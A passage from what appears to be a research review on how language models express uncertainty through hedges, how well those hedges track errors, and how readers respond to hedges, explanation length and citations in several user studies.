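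The study's other measure, faithfulness divergence, has the same limitation. It is how much a reader's belief changes on learning whether the answer was right, multiplied by a factor that is larger when readers agree on how confident the answer sounded. A wrong answer that sounds certain to all readers therefore counts heavily. On SQuAD 2.0, this measure fell by 66% when the hedges were based on agreement between answers, but it fell almost as much, by 62%, when they were based on the uninformative original wording.

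The rewritten hedges were more informative than those prompted by the hedging instruction on the two datasets without passages. With agreement as the estimate, their AUROC was 0.636 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 0.664 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.565 and 0.627 for the hedging instruction.

How well the correction works also depends on the questions used to fit it. Calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 59% when the correction was fitted on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 31% when it was fitted on MMLU. The models were less overconfident on MMLU, so the correction learned there was too mild. A company would therefore need to fit the correction on graded answers to questions like its own.

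### Hedges on what the model recalls

A hedge on a whole answer doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the sources or the model's memory. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026), Pham and Tran built a system that reports information from the sources separately from information from the model's memory. In one example, the supplied information wrongly listed the Alabama Hall of Fame as an award John Steinbeck received. The answer repeated this and added that, as far as the model knew, he had received the Nobel Prize in Literature.

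The questions came with facts from Wikidata, a public database, rather than prose passages. Each of the 675 questions appeared in four versions. One had the correct facts, one lacked a needed fact, one replaced that fact with a wrong one, and one included both the right fact and the wrong one.

The system does not leave the hedges to the model alone. Before answering, the model writes short notes on what it knows about the question, and it does this six times. A small trained network estimates the probability *p* that each note is true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The system then calculates a confidence score for the note:

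Confidence = *pU* / (*pU* + 1 − *p*)

*U* is 2 for a note that would help answer the question and 0.25 for one that wouldn't. The system labels the note "I am confident" at 0.8 or above, "I believe" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. The system then prompts the model to use matching hedges in its answer.

The labels therefore depend on usefulness as well as truth. If a helpful note has a 50% chance of being true, its score is 0.67 and its label is "I believe". An unhelpful note with the same chance scores 0.20 and gets the weakest label. A helpful note is labeled "I am confident" once its chance of being true reaches 67%.

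The table shows how often the recalled claims in the final answers were right.

| Wording of the claim | Qwen3.5-35B: claims | Right | Llama-3.1-8B: claims | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

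The hedges were in the right order for both models, but Qwen left them out of 67% of its claims despite the instruction. Qwen's percentages imply about 993 wrong claims, of which 70 had "I believe" or similar wording and 71 had "not sure" or similar. Only 14% of its wrong claims therefore expressed doubt, compared with 5% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55 under the formula for yes/no signals. Llama followed the instruction more often. It expressed doubt in 41% of its wrong claims and 22% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.60.

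Words of certainty also helped predict errors. Ranking claims marked as confident as the least doubtful, followed by unmarked claims, raises the AUROC to 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. These figures are less precise than the number of claims suggests, because each question appears up to four times.

The hedges on the notes also improved the system's answers. When Pham and Tran labelled every note "I am confident", the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell by 7.1 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama, and false notes misled the models more often.

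An answer that reports both sources can also warn the reader that they disagree. When the supplied fact was wrong, Qwen gave a wrong answer with no warning in 69% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 11% with the two-part answers. But a reported conflict is a better sign of a wrong supplied fact than of a wrong final answer. It appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers to these questions, but in only about half of the wrong ones. The conflicts may also have been unusually easy to notice, because "George Washington" was the false answer for 101 of the 675 questions.

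### Whether the wording or the estimate carries the information

The rewriting experiment gives the clearest evidence, because Yeh and colleagues changed only the confidence estimate and kept the phrase list and rewriting model the same. On SQuAD 2.0, the AUROC of the hedges ranged from 0.488 to 0.588 depending on the estimate. Some information was lost when the estimates were turned into hedges. AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.588 for agreement between answers, and from 0.647 to 0.557 for token probabilities.

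Pham and Tran's results are consistent with this. The small network separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, well above the 0.62 and 0.63 for the wording of the final claims. The comparison is approximate because an answer may draw on several notes, and its claim may be wrong even if one of them is true.

Prompted hedges aren't based on a separate confidence estimate, but they can still express the model's uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were much more informative than its numerical confidence, so hedges may be the better measure of uncertainty for some closed models.

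A program that already has a good estimate of the probability that an answer is correct can use that number directly to decide whether to search again or withhold the answer, without turning it into hedges and reading them back. In that case, the hedges are useful only to people who notice them and interpret them as intended.

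## How readers respond to hedges and length

Readers notice hedges and tend to rely less on hedged answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. A hedge therefore helps most when the answer is wrong and the reader has another way to find the right one. Readers also have more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra text doesn't help them spot errors.

### Hedges in an AI search engine

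In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to retrieval-augmented question answering. They asked 404 people in the US eight yes/no medical questions and let everyone search the web. Most participants also saw answers, with links to sources, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated these answers, and half of them were wrong.

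In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were as likely to be right as unhedged ones.

| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
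|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, mainly because the AI's wrong answers misled the others. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI.

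Random hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. The first-person group's accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). Even when the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, this group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge.

A first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised readers' accuracy further, to 52.0%. On right answers, it lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy on right answers more, from 94.8% to 83.1%.

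These results come from a search engine that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate one, readers would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly doubt. First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

### Accurate and misplaced hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) compared hedges placed only on errors with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The study used a puzzle rather than questions about documents. A person who can see the finished pattern tells GPT-4.1 which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The model sees the pieces but not the pattern, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit more than one of them.

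The researchers showed each of 210 people in the UK one of five versions of recorded exchanges. The model had chosen the right piece on only about 36% of turns. For each placement, participants could accept it, undo it, ask the model to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
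| Message and a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People couldn't tell from the original messages which placements were right. A precise description helped considerably, even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the instruction.

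The researchers knew which placements were wrong and put hedges on about half of those, so that the hedges would be accurate. Readers accepted 34% of the hedged errors, down from 59% when the same turns had only a description. Their acceptance of right placements fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. A working system couldn't place hedges this way because it wouldn't know which of its answers were wrong.

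The more realistic version added a hedge whenever the model spread its stated probabilities widely across the pieces. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have marked errors nearly as often.

| Type of turn | Accepted with description alone | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
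| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Acceptance of hedged errors fell less than it did with accurate hedges, and the drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of hedged correct placements fell much more, but that result comes from only 13 turns and the researchers didn't test it separately. Across all correct placements, hedged or not, acceptance fell by 18 points, which narrowly missed significance.

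People still accepted 62% of the errors that the model's hedges missed, up from 56%, perhaps because an answer without a hedge looks safer when other answers have one. However, the researchers didn't test this difference either, and when hedges were accurate, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. Kim and colleagues' participants also became more careful with unhedged answers. It is therefore uncertain whether hedging some answers makes people more likely to accept errors in the others.

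Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences. Asking the model to verify a placement counted as not accepting it. In a live exchange, a misplaced hedge might therefore lead a user to ask one extra question rather than reject a correct move.

### When a hedge does more good than harm

The model's own hedges appeared in 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. If a person judged all 42, a 16-point drop in acceptance of the wrong turns would prevent about 4.6 mistaken acceptances, while a 38-point drop for the right turns would lose about 4.9 correct ones. The gain and loss are nearly equal, even though most of the hedges were on errors.

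If a hedge instead lowers acceptance equally for right and wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, hedging helps only when more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded would meet this condition, since 64% of the hedged answers were wrong.

A more accurate model that hedged at the same rates could fail the test. The models in that study hedged in about 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. If a model with those rates got only 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, about 25 wrong answers and 100 right ones would contain a hedge, so four out of five hedged answers would be right.

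Those hedges could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a question about drug doses. They would also do less harm if readers checked the answer instead of rejecting it.

### Confidence in longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how hedges and length affect readers' confidence. After reading a model's explanation of its answer, 301 people in the US estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models answered multiple-choice or trivia questions without retrieval.

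When readers saw ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about errors that those probabilities contained.

In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

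The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lower for answers that expressed more doubt. Readers were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't.

Long explanations made readers more confident but apparently no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The researchers found moderate evidence that the two didn't differ, and suggest that people used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

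Trusting an answer more because it is longer is risky, since longer answers are often more likely to contain an error. The experiment varied the explanation but kept the answer the same, so it shows that length can increase readers' confidence, but not that they would overlook more errors in a long answer with many separate claims.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated accurate hedging by keeping only the cases in the existing data where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

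Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers did not become more accurate when the hedges matched the model's confidence. The participants could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know enough to choose a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their final answers.

### Citations and links

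Links can help readers check a hedged claim, but they can also increase trust even if readers don't open them. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people in the US. Participants read responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small but statistically significant effect. In some responses, the researchers replaced one link with a broken, invalid or invented one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison understates the difference between good and bad links because two of the nine original responses already had invented references, which the researchers left unchanged.

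Another group saw coloured highlights instead of links. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The highlights lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Responses with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours.

If people saw the two versions equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together had almost no effect. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone. Marking well-supported claims may offset the trust lost by marking doubtful ones.

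The experiment measured trust but didn't test whether people could tell accurate responses from inaccurate ones. It also included only people in the US. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. Many current users may therefore respond differently from the participants.

People sometimes judge a citation by its publisher's name. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. Participants reported scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking on them. Some reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

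Kim and colleagues' results suggest that hedges can encourage people to check answers, though not necessarily through the links provided. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, but they did not open significantly more links when an answer was hedged. Across the groups that saw AI answers, people opened a link for about a third of the questions, although they reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds.

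*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which people opened more sources after a hedge. Participants checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The study had only six participants, so it can suggest what a larger experiment should test but can't establish the effect.

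Half of the pilot's answers were correct, apparently whether or not the source matched, so a reader who rejected every answer with an unrelated source would have rejected many correct ones.
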